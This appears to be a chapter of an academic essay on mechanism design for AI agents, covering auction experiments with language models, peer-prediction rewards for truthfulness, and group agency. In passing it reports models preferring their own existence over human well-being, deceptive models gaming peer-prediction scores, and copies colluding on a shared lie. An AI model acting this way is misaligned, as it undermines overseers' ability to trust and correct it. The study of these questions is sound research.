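On any of these readings, the instructions matter a great deal. Bergemann and colleagues note that in most settings the analysis has to treat the agent's preferences as conditional on its instructions, such as an order to go and make a million dollars. The participant in a mechanism is therefore a model together with its instructions. This helps premise 2, since a principal who faces a fine can pass the incentive on by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. It also means that tests of a model without a task are weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it has one.

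### Tests of consistency

The largest test of this kind is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues put each question in both orders and repeated it, which gave them a probability for each preference. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

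P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

fitted the answers as well as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better the fit, the closer the model is to having a single ranking of outcomes with some noise.

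They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. The rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences across different framings of the same comparison.

This is good evidence for the metaphorical reading, and Bergemann and colleagues cite it as such. It supports premise 2 much less directly, because the models only said which world they would prefer, without having to give anything up or pay for it. Averaging over the two orders also hides some instability, because a model that always answers A is counted as indifferent rather than inconsistent. Averaging is a sensible way to look for an underlying ranking, but an agent in a market sees each offer once, in one wording. Earlier experiments reviewed by Mazeika and colleagues found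 that models chose rationally when dividing a budget, but only in a handful of scenarios.

The content of the preferences may also be a problem. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models placed their own existence above human well-being, despite training meant to prevent such outputs. If such preferences carry over into action, a designer's payments have to outweigh them. Coherence makes an agent predictable, but there may still be no payment the designer can offer that would change its behavior.

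### Bidding in second-price auctions

Auctions allow a sharper test because the best bid is known. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran five models through seven auction formats from the experimental literature on people. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against each other. In the simplest setting, each bidder had a private value between 0 and 49 dollars. The experimenters told every bidder to maximise its expected profit, so they tested whether the models could work out how to bid to achieve that goal. They did not test whether a model would care about the price without being told to.

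The table gives the average gap between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. In the last column, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its value. The human figures are approximate because they are reconstructed from published summaries.

| Bidder | Second-price, private values | First-price, private values | Second-price, common value |
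|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 25 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 28 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 38 | 32 |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as the theory predicts when it knew what the item was worth to it. It did much worse in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win such an auction, so a bidder who doesn't allow for this pays too much. Strategy-proofness does not cover this case, and better reasoning only partly made up for its absence.

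In second-price auctions, the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too low, whereas people mostly bid too high. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) looked for the reason in the short plans that four models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but under the second-price rule its only effect is to lose auctions that were worth winning.

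GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 per cent of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids under those rules are two thirds of the value, the whole value and twice the value, so premise 2 clearly failed in this experiment. GPT-4o did respond to some rules. Shah and colleagues found that 63 per cent of decisive bids came in the last period of a simulated online auction with a fixed closing time, but only 7 per cent did when late bids extended the auction.

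If all bidders bid below their values by the same proportion, the item still goes to whoever values it most, and only the seller loses. But if different models underbid by different amounts, the item can go to someone who values it less. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B bid 5.30 dollars below its value on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 0.50 below. If an item is worth 30 dollars to a principal with a Gemma agent and 28 to one with a Claude agent, typical bids would be 24.70 and 27.50, and the principal who values the item less would get it.

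In the standard setting, these errors nearly disappear with more capable models. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Many of the models' plans included the proof that truthful bidding is best.

But the result depended on how the rules were worded, so testing a mechanism under one description doesn't show how agents will behave under another. One version described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, which didn't change the auction itself. Under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact truthfulness to an average error of 8.70 dollars, on values averaging about 24.50. In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and followed it, although the auction was not first-price. Gemini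 2.5 Flash's average error rose to 2.24 dollars, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

### Rules that are easy to see through

If misunderstanding is the problem, simpler rules might help. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined *obvious* strategy-proofness, which only some strategy-proof rules satisfy. It requires that whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

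The sealed second-price auction fails this test. If an agent values an item at 30 dollars, the worst result of bidding 30 is to gain nothing, while the best result of bidding 25 is to win at a price of zero and gain 30. To see that 30 is still the better bid, the agent has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. In a clock auction, the price rises step by step, each agent says whether it is staying in, and the last one left wins at the price where its final rival dropped out. If the clock stands at 20, an agent that leaves gains nothing, and one that stays with a plan to leave at 30 can't lose money, so it can see that staying is at least as good without considering what its rivals might do.

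The clock helped all four older models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30, GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50, Gemini 2.0 Flash's from $1.60 to $1.20, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from $0.50 to $0.10. However, an interface that suits weak models may not work for stronger ones. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so there were no clock bids to measure.

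Explaining the auction in the prompt also helped. Telling the older models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay cut their average error from 3.20 dollars to 1.95, and describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one cut it to 1.29. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty prompts, and after correcting for that number, these two gains fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Asking the models to think about their opponents made bids worse, and so did telling them to be risk-averse, which raised the average error to 4.71. Risk aversion doesn't change the best bid in a second-price auction, so a principal who tells an agent to be careful could make its bids less truthful with no benefit to the principal.

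The models' written plans were a poor guide to their bids. None of the 600 plans written after the helpful sentence repeated its point, although the bids had improved. When prompted to consider the worst case, the models wrote a lot about worst cases in their plans but barely changed their bids. An overseer would learn more about whether agents respond to an incentive by changing it and watching their bids than by reading their explanations.

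In deferred acceptance, the older models ranked an average of 4.2 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. A reminder that a rejection only passes the application to the next choice reduced this to 0.2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a series of yes-or-no questions, a format that is obviously strategy-proof for some priority orders but not for all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then made no errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 decisions wrong. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents largely behaved as matching theory predicts and mentioned dominant strategies unprompted. It predicts that misunderstanding of the rules will be a much smaller problem in markets of such agents than in human markets, but cautions that behaviour can vary with the wording and with how much reasoning the agents do.

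### Agents that trade for people

In the laboratory an agent receives its valuation as a number, but an agent that represents a person has to find out what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and their agents then haggled in a chat channel without further human input. Each person had a $100 budget, paid out afterwards as a gift card adjusted for gains and losses, so the money went to the people and not to their agents. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

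Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. The median price was 12 dollars. The same broken bicycle sold for 65 dollars through Opus and 38 through Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. The agents could follow instructions, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

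The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. They rated their deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred the Haiku run's results. This matters for the argument about fines because a principal who can't tell that an agent is costing them money won't replace it or correct its instructions.

Project Swap, the book exchange that followed, had a similar result. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did. Neither experiment used an incentive-compatible rule. The agents haggled openly, so a better bargainer could gain at another's expense, an advantage that a strategy-proof rule is meant to remove. The gaps between models are therefore a reason to try such rules, but they aren't evidence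 of how agents would behave under them.

One result from Project Swap does carry over to deferred acceptance. Its agents, which knew their owners only from a short chat, put 39 per cent of pairs of books in the wrong order. Such an agent could report its ranking honestly in deferred acceptance and still misrepresent its owner that often. The older models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which knew their preferences and only had to report them, got about 4 per cent of pairs wrong. The tasks differ, and agents would presumably do better if they knew their owners longer, but the comparison suggests that not knowing what the owner wants is now a larger source of error than bad strategy. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reaches a related view from the history of trading rules. In her account, the main limit on market design was once the rationality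 of traders and is now how much participants can report of what they know and want.

Simulated markets make such errors easier to study, since the experimenter knows what every customer wanted. In Microsoft's open-source *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for synthetic customers and businesses search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can measure how much value the customers obtain and how easily other agents can manipulate them. A second-price auction experiment leaves out the search and sales talk, where an honest agent may make mistakes before it bids.

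### Where premise 2 holds now

Premise 2 fits a recent reasoning model that has clear instructions to maximise a sum of money, knows what the item is worth, faces a rule stated in familiar words, and works for someone who pays and checks its bills. An autobidder for computing time comes close to this, as do trading and procurement agents with a fixed budget and a measurable goal. The theory now describes the behaviour of these agents better than it describes that of people.

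Agents follow the theory less closely when their instructions don't mention cost, when the item's value depends on what others know, or when the counterparty can talk to the agent and exploit its tendency to be helpful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many other agents. Laboratory auctions, in which three copies of one model each make a single decision, are very different from those settings.

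A population of agents may respond to incentives even if its members do not. If fines make careless agents expensive and principals drop the expensive ones, careful agents will make up more of the market, even if no agent considers the fines. This requires principals to be attentive and agents to act often enough for the costs to show. It works badly against rare, serious harms, because the first offence may do the damage, and it does nothing about an agent whose owner is anonymous or has stopped watching. A platform can still require a deposit from such an agent or shut it out. Shutting it out works whatever the agent wants, because it prevents the agent from acting on the platform rather than giving it an incentive to behave differently.

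## Reward schemes for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

A platform can shut out an agent without knowing its goals. Rewards and fines are harder to set because their effect depends on the agent's goals and abilities, which the designer may not know. Bergemann and colleagues study what a designer can still achieve without this knowledge. They assume that each agent adds the designer's reward to whatever it already cares about, then does whatever gives it the highest total. This is the part of premise 2 that the experiments only partly support.

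### Agents that act as well as report

In an ordinary auction, bidders only send messages, and the auctioneer decides the outcome and carries it out. An agent that manages a company's payments also acts, so the designer has to consider what it will do after it reports. Bergemann and colleagues describe each agent by its *type*, which covers its preferences, the actions it can take, the information it has, and its beliefs about the other agents, including what they believe about it. Each agent knows its own type, but the designer has only a rough idea of how likely each type is.

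An agent can misstate its preferences in any direction, but it can only understate its abilities, so the designer has fewer lies to deter. For example, a payments agent that can execute transfers can act as if it could only draft them, but an agent that can only draft them will fail any test that involves a real transfer.

However, an agent may combine a lie with disobedience. Suppose the designer wants a payments agent to draft transfers but not make them. If the agent admits it can make transfers, it earns 3 for drafting and faces a fine of 10 for making one. If it claims it can only draft, it earns 2 for drafting, and the designer sets no fine because a transfer seems impossible. Making a transfer is worth 5 to the agent but forfeits the drafting fee. Lying and then drafting earns 2 instead of 3, and telling the truth and then making a transfer yields 5 − 10 = −5. But an agent that lies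 and then makes a transfer gets 5. The designer can prevent this by fining transfers after either report. This costs honest agents nothing, since those that can't make transfers never pay the fine.

The rules therefore have to secure honesty and obedience together. Bergemann and colleagues' version of the revelation principle for groups of agents covers any procedure in which agents send messages, receive private replies, perhaps learn more about the world, and then act. The designer can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of such a procedure by asking each agent for its type and privately sending it a plan, which specifies an action for each thing the agent might learn later. Reporting honestly and following the plan is then an equilibrium. The classical proof carries over because an agent that can pass for a weaker type could also have sent that type's messages in the original procedure,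 so the new rules give it no new way to lie or disobey.

### Scoring each agent against the other

The designer still has to make honesty worthwhile without being able to check the reports. If the agents' types are correlated, each agent can use its own type to help predict the others' reports, and the designer can pay each agent according to how well its report predicts theirs. The payment uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest average score for stating the probabilities it really believes. Bergemann and colleagues use the quadratic rule. Each agent's report implies a probability for every possible report by the other agent. The agent's score is twice the probability assigned to the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

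In the paper's example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two agents. In state 1, both have type H. In state 0, one has type L and the other has type H, assigned at random. The human wants both agents to choose action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0. Each agent prefers to choose action 1 itself, whatever the state, so without rewards both always choose 1 and the human gets the right result half the time. An L agent knows that the state is 0, but an H agent can't be sure. The human needs to know both agents' types to work out the state.

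An H agent thinks the other agent has type H with probability ⅔, while an L agent is certain of it. If both agents report H, for instance, each scores 2 × ⅔ − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9. The four possible scores are:

| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

The designer tells both agents to choose 1 if both report H, and to choose 0 otherwise. It prohibits every other action and subtracts from each agent's reward whatever that agent gains from the prescribed action. The agents no longer have a reason to prefer 1, so only the score matters to them.

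Suppose the other agent is honest. An H agent expects ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H, and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Either type expects 2/9 more from telling the truth than from lying, and the human gets the right actions every time.

Bergemann and colleagues generalise this to two or more agents and any finite number of types. The main condition is that no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the other agents. Rewards of this form can then implement any set of plans the agents can carry out. The theorem holds however hostile the agents' own preferences are, because the designer can cancel a hostile preference as easily as a mild one.

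### Useless equilibria under the same rewards

The theorem guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. This matters in the example, though Bergemann and colleagues do not check it for other equilibria. Once the designer has cancelled the agents' own payoffs, agents of every type care only about the scores in the table. The reports then form a game of chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way. If the other agent reports H, the best reply is L, which earns 1 instead of 7/9. If the other reports L, the best reply is H, which earns 1/9 instead of −1.

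One agent always saying L and the other always saying H is therefore also an equilibrium. Their reports carry no information, both agents choose 0 every time, and the human gets the right result half the time, as with no rewards. The agent that always says L earns 1 on average, compared with ⅔ when both are honest, so it prefers this equilibrium to the honest one. In another equilibrium, both agents ignore their types and say H with probability ⅚. Each then earns ⅔ on average, the same as when both are honest.

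Researchers call such schemes *peer prediction* and have long known about the problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that the original version has untruthful equilibria that often pay more than the truthful one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, when there are two possible signals and the participants are alike, a designer can choose and adjust the scoring rule so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than any other. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), the uninformative equilibria still exist but pay nothing.

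These repairs help if agents settle on the equilibrium that pays best, but agents that learn by trial and error may not. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses the simplest scheme, which pays two agents when their answers match. In the paper's standard case, agents that keep adjusting to each other drift towards always giving one answer, regardless of what they have seen.

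A stronger fix is to score agents across many similar tasks. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) gives rules under which telling the truth maximises a participant's expected payment whatever the others report. An agent that always gives the same answer earns nothing under such scoring, because its reports don't vary with anyone else's. This suits questions such as whether each of a thousand pieces of code contains a bug, but is less suited to questions about the agent's own goals, because those are the same in every task and so don't provide independent observations.

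### Peer prediction with language models

Bergemann and colleagues' designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get those probabilities from a language model instead. Several participant models answer a question, and an "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after it reads another's. The second participant's score is

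log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If the expert gives an answer a probability of 10 per cent, then raises it to 40 per cent after reading another participant's answer, that participant scores log 4, about 1.39. If the probability instead falls to 5 per cent, the score is about −0.69. The idea is that honest and informative answers make it easier to predict what others will say, so no one needs to know the correct answer to score them.

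Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. This is a stronger result than Bergemann and colleagues show for their rewards, although other equilibria may give equally high rewards. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared prior beliefs unrealistic, but they also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium without it if the pool of participants and experts is large and drawn from the same varied population.

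They tested the scores as a training signal. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size, and this second round did not use the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters, rated the answers directly.

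The scores also separated honest models from deceptive ones better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

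The method can reward deceptive models when there are many of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, since even with three deceptive participants, a model would on the whole have raised its score by switching to honesty. Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against participants that coordinate their answers.

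These experiments support premise 2 only indirectly, because the models didn't weigh a reward against goals of their own. The researchers used the scores to pick training examples, and training changed the models.

### Rewards without a limit

Both approaches depend on what a reward to an AI agent is. In Bergemann and colleagues' general theorem, the designer multiplies the score by a scale large enough to outweigh M, the most an agent could gain by lying, measured in the agent's own terms. The scale has to be at least M/δ, where δ measures how far apart the beliefs of the two most similar types are. With the beliefs in the H and L example, δ is 2/9, so if lying could gain an agent 1 unit, a scale of 4.5 would be enough. If the two types instead put the chance that the other agent is type H at 70 and 69 per cent, δ would be 0.0002 and the scale would have to be 5,000. If the agents' types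 are independent, all of an agent's types have the same beliefs about the other agent, so δ is 0 and no scale works.

If the participants were people, bets this large would soon exceed what they own. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards for AI agents are free and unbounded, because a designer can raise a number in a training program without paying anyone. This assumption does not hold in a marketplace that pays or fines an agent's principal, since that money is real and limited.

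A reward that is a training signal needs no funding, but it may change the preferences that the designer meant to offset. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models an agent that responds to training by changing its bias and carries the new bias into situations where it had no training. In this model, the best training usually over-corrects the agent in the situations it covers, so that the correction carries over to the rest. Under a more pessimistic objective, it may be best to under-correct or not to train at all. The peer reward subtracts the payoff the agent originally got from each action, so it subtracts the wrong amount if training has changed that payoff.

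Very large rewards or penalties also make training less reliable. *PROVE* (2026) studies language-model agents that judge one another's work. Suppose an agent has no evidence about a piece of work that is correct with probability p. It earns 10p on average by accepting the work and 10(1 − p) by rejecting it, so it does best to accept anything that is probably correct. A penalty for accepting harmful mistakes can correct this, but its weight has to exceed about 11 in the environment that *PROVE* examines, and the required weight grows without limit as the work becomes more reliable. Rare, heavily penalised mistakes then account for most of the variation in rewards, which makes it hard for the agent to learn from anything else.

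A platform can easily apply an infinite penalty to an action it can block in advance. Otherwise the designer has to see what the agent did, and sometimes also learn the state of the world, since the agent's gain from an action may depend on that state.

Knowing the agents' beliefs may be the most demanding requirement. In the H and L example, an agent should say H only if it thinks the other agent has less than a 5/6 chance of saying H. The designer expects H agents to put this chance at 2/3. If they instead put it at 90 per cent, they will say L, and the scheme fails even though the other agent is honest and no one is colluding. Bergemann and colleagues present the scheme as a benchmark and say they also want mechanisms that depend less on such details.

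Copies of a single model raise a different problem. When two copies are certain that they have the same type, the quadratic rule gives each a reward of 1 if their reports match and −1 if they don't. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium, but the copies score just as well if both make the same false claim. Scaling up the rewards doesn't help, because it raises the reward for the shared lie just as much.

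### Coupling two agents' rewards

Bergemann and colleagues' second scheme needs no reports. Two agents each choose a number, and the human wants both numbers to equal θ, which the agents know and the human does not. Each agent would like its own number to be θ + b, where b is its bias. The human's loss is the sum of the two squared errors. The human doesn't know the biases, but knows that they point in opposite directions and how to work out each from the other. The designer rewards both agents according to the difference D between their numbers.

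The formula is simple when the biases are equal and opposite, such as 1 and −1. Each agent then receives a penalty of ½(1/η − 1)D², where η is a small number that the designer chooses. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5D². It moves the agents' choices from θ + 1 and θ − 1 to θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, which reduces the loss from 1 + 1 = 2 to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the first agent moved up to θ + 0.2, it would gain 0.17 by getting closer to its own ideal, but its penalty would rise by 0.225, from 0.18 to 0.405.

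The human does not need to know the size of the biases or the direction of each agent's bias. The same penalty reduces the loss from 18 to 0.18 if the biases are 3 and −3. The equilibrium is unique, so the agents cannot settle into a useless one, as they can under the peer reward. The loss approaches zero as η does, but the penalty for any given disagreement grows without limit.

Punishing disagreement works here because the natural compromise between equal and opposite biases is θ. If the biases are 2 and −1, the same penalty brings the agents together at the wrong place, with choices of about θ + 0.65 and θ + 0.35 and a loss of 0.545. Bergemann and colleagues' full formula corrects for this if the designer knows that the first agent's bias is always twice the size of the second's. The first agent then pays 6.17D² and the second pays 2.83D², which reduces the loss to 0.045. But the first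 agent could undo most of this gain by paying the second to move up with it, which would leave both better off and raise the loss to about 0.51.

Copies of one model would probably have the same bias. If both agents have a bias of 1, both choose θ + 1, so they never disagree and the loss is 2 with or without the penalty. Models from different developers may also share biases if they learned from similar data. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases have no known relationship.

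The economist Lynne Kiesling, writing in Knowledge Problem, objects that a designer has to build this coupling by hand, from beliefs fixed in advance, in a model where nothing changes over time. She prefers systems that correct themselves, such as electricity markets in which household devices bid every few minutes and cut back according to the resulting price. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula, those on real-time prices saved 27 per cent on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. The trial is good evidence that frequent price changes can keep a population within a known physical limit, but weaker evidence about agents with unknown goals, since water heaters do not hide their abilities or try to influence the price.

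### Competition among misaligned providers

Competition may also help when no one designs the rewards. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who takes advice from several AI models. Each model's provider cares about what the user does, and fixes how its model will converse before the user decides how to use the model. No provider has to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, must be within ε of the user's utility for every action and state of the world.

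One of their examples is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each care about the patient but also gain 0.2 when the doctor prescribes their own drug and lose 0.2 when the doctor prescribes their rival's. These biases cancel, so the average of the two utilities equals the patient's benefit. If honest advice would help the patient more than the current advice, it would also raise this average, so at least one company would gain by offering it. The doctor would then choose that company's model. Bad advice from both companies therefore can't be an equilibrium.

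In general, Collina and colleagues prove that the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2ε lower than with a perfectly aligned model. This holds in *every* equilibrium, which is stronger than the guarantee for the peer reward. The result needs no further assumptions if the user tests all the models and then relies on the best one. If the user instead consults all of them for each decision, it also requires that a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action.

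Collina and colleagues tested the condition by checking whether a mixture of models matches a target better than any single model. They created 100 artificial advisers by rewording the instructions to a language model, and had them judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and rate films. The best weighted average had 52 per cent less squared error than the best single adviser on the ethical scenarios, and 71 per cent less on the films. A plain average did worse than the best single adviser on the films, so the weights matter. In the ethical test, the "human" was the same language model with another prompt, but the film test used real people's ratings. Another test compared nine language models with people's answers to American opinion polls, and combinations again did better than the best single model. These tests all measured average error, but the theorem requires a small gap for every outcome that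 could matter.

In simulated markets of up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem allows and usually did better. Adding a second provider often improved the user's results substantially.

A market could satisfy the condition by chance if every developer tries to match the user's preferences and their errors are random and independent. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models would then be enough. For 10 actions, 10 states of the world, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives 415 models. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case, but there are only a handful of leading developers and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

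Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium their providers play may be very hard to compute, and that their user has to draw the right conclusions from the models' output. They also assume that all users have the same preferences. Competition can't remove a bias that every provider shares. If all of them gain when users spend more time talking to their models, every weighted average of their utilities includes that gain, and no provider has a reason to offer advice that sends the user away sooner.

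## When a population of agents counts as a group agent

When Bergemann and colleagues couple the rewards of two agents with opposite biases, the pair chooses almost exactly what one unbiased agent would choose. Premise 3 is that a population steered by such rewards is only a collection of separate agents, and is safer for that reason. Testing this premise requires a criterion for when many agents together make up a single agent.

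### Beliefs, goals and action

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states motivating it towards how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both with some consistency. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. This criterion doesn't require a brain or consciousness, so robots and organisations can meet it. A company's sales forecast works as a belief if the company orders stock based on it, even if no employee trusts it.

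In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies the conditions to companies, courts and states as well as to AI systems. On this view, a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence built from people and procedures instead of electronics.

Many groups are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street are a random collection, and List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Strikers coordinate and may share intentions, but each still acts as an individual. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree. A company with feuding directors, for example, is still an agent if its behaviour makes sense only as the pursuit of company goals.

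### The argument that a steered market is an aggregate

In the auction for computing time, the closest thing to a shared belief is a price. When agent A pays 4.5 cents for the front place, that charge sums up what the delay costs B and C. The bidders don't use this information to decide anything jointly; each looks at prices and makes its own choice.

A shared goal is harder to find. A, B and C each try to get their own owner's request served early. The provider wants to maximize total value, and the auction implements that aim as a formula for sorting bids. The payments are designed to achieve it even though none of the bidders pursues it.

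Nothing in the population corrects poor collective outcomes, either. For example, total value falls when bidders with limited budgets scale their bids by different amounts. An agent that aimed to maximise total value would notice the shortfall and try something else, but the auction keeps sorting bids as before. Although the provider may step in, it isn't one of the bidders.

If a group agent needs beliefs, goals and some consistency in acting on them, and the bidders jointly have none of these, they are an aggregate rather than a group agent. This argument is strong for the bidders but weaker for the institution, which also includes the rules and the records. If these are included, the sorting formula starts to look like a goal and the list of bids like a belief.

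### Predicting a market as if it had aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An observer who assumes that the computing auction "wants" the greatest total value will predict every order of service correctly.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances. The paper simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point but is harmed by the world's total. Each country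 sets its pollution level by a voting rule.

Under VCG, the model with five agents is exactly right because a country behaves like a single agent with its own ideal pollution level. For example, if we ignore the harm from global pollution, a country might have two citizens who value a pollution level q at 6q − q² and 2q − q². The first would like q to be 3 and the second would like 1. VCG maximises the sum, 8q − 2q², so the country chooses 2, which is neither citizen's ideal. If a tax lowers the first citizen's valuation to 4q − q², the country moves to 1.5.

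Jørgensen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict how each country would respond to changes in its citizens' preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95 per cent under VCG and by 89 per cent when the median voter decided. When a randomly drawn citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 per cent. Part of that failure is due to chance, since no one can predict the result of a draw from a fixed set of preferences. Still, VCG, the standard incentive-compatible mechanism, scored highest for collective agency, which counts against premise 3.

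List replies to Dennett that successful prediction is evidence of agency, not agency itself. Jørgensen and colleagues also do not claim that their definition captures everything philosophers mean by "agency". List argues that we should treat companies as real agents because social scientists cannot explain what companies do without ascribing goals to them. An auction with published rules is different because we can predict everything it does from the formula and the bids, so ascribing a goal to it explains nothing more.

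This answer works for a short formula. It would work less well for a market whose prices come from a large trained model, since nobody could predict the prices by reading the model's code. The best way to predict them might then be to ask what goals the system appears to pursue.

### How separate agents come to act as one

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be an agent, except in a trivial sense, if every member follows a fixed policy regardless of its circumstances and the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on. This result would apply to a crowd of programs that always bid the same way, but mostly not to language-model agents, because a capable bidder that tells the truth in a second-price auction would bid differently if the payment rule changed.

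Common goals are not enough to make a group into one agent. In another of their examples, two agents receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing option 0 is an equilibrium, but a single agent controlling both choices would always choose option 1 for both. The pair does behave like that single agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice.

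Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, provides similar evidence from an experiment with language models. Groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to take complementary roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a personality, and 200 in which agents also had to think about what the others might do. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably carried information about the group's next error only in the last set. Riedl concludes that prompts alone can turn an aggregate into an integrated collective.

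The groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, and Riedl warns that such patterns also arise in very simple systems and don't imply sophisticated thought. The experiment measured coordination towards a target the experimenter had set, so it provides evidence about whether a group acts consistently but almost none about whether it has goals of its own. Still, many principals would tell a negotiating agent to anticipate the other side, which is close to the instruction that changed the groups here.

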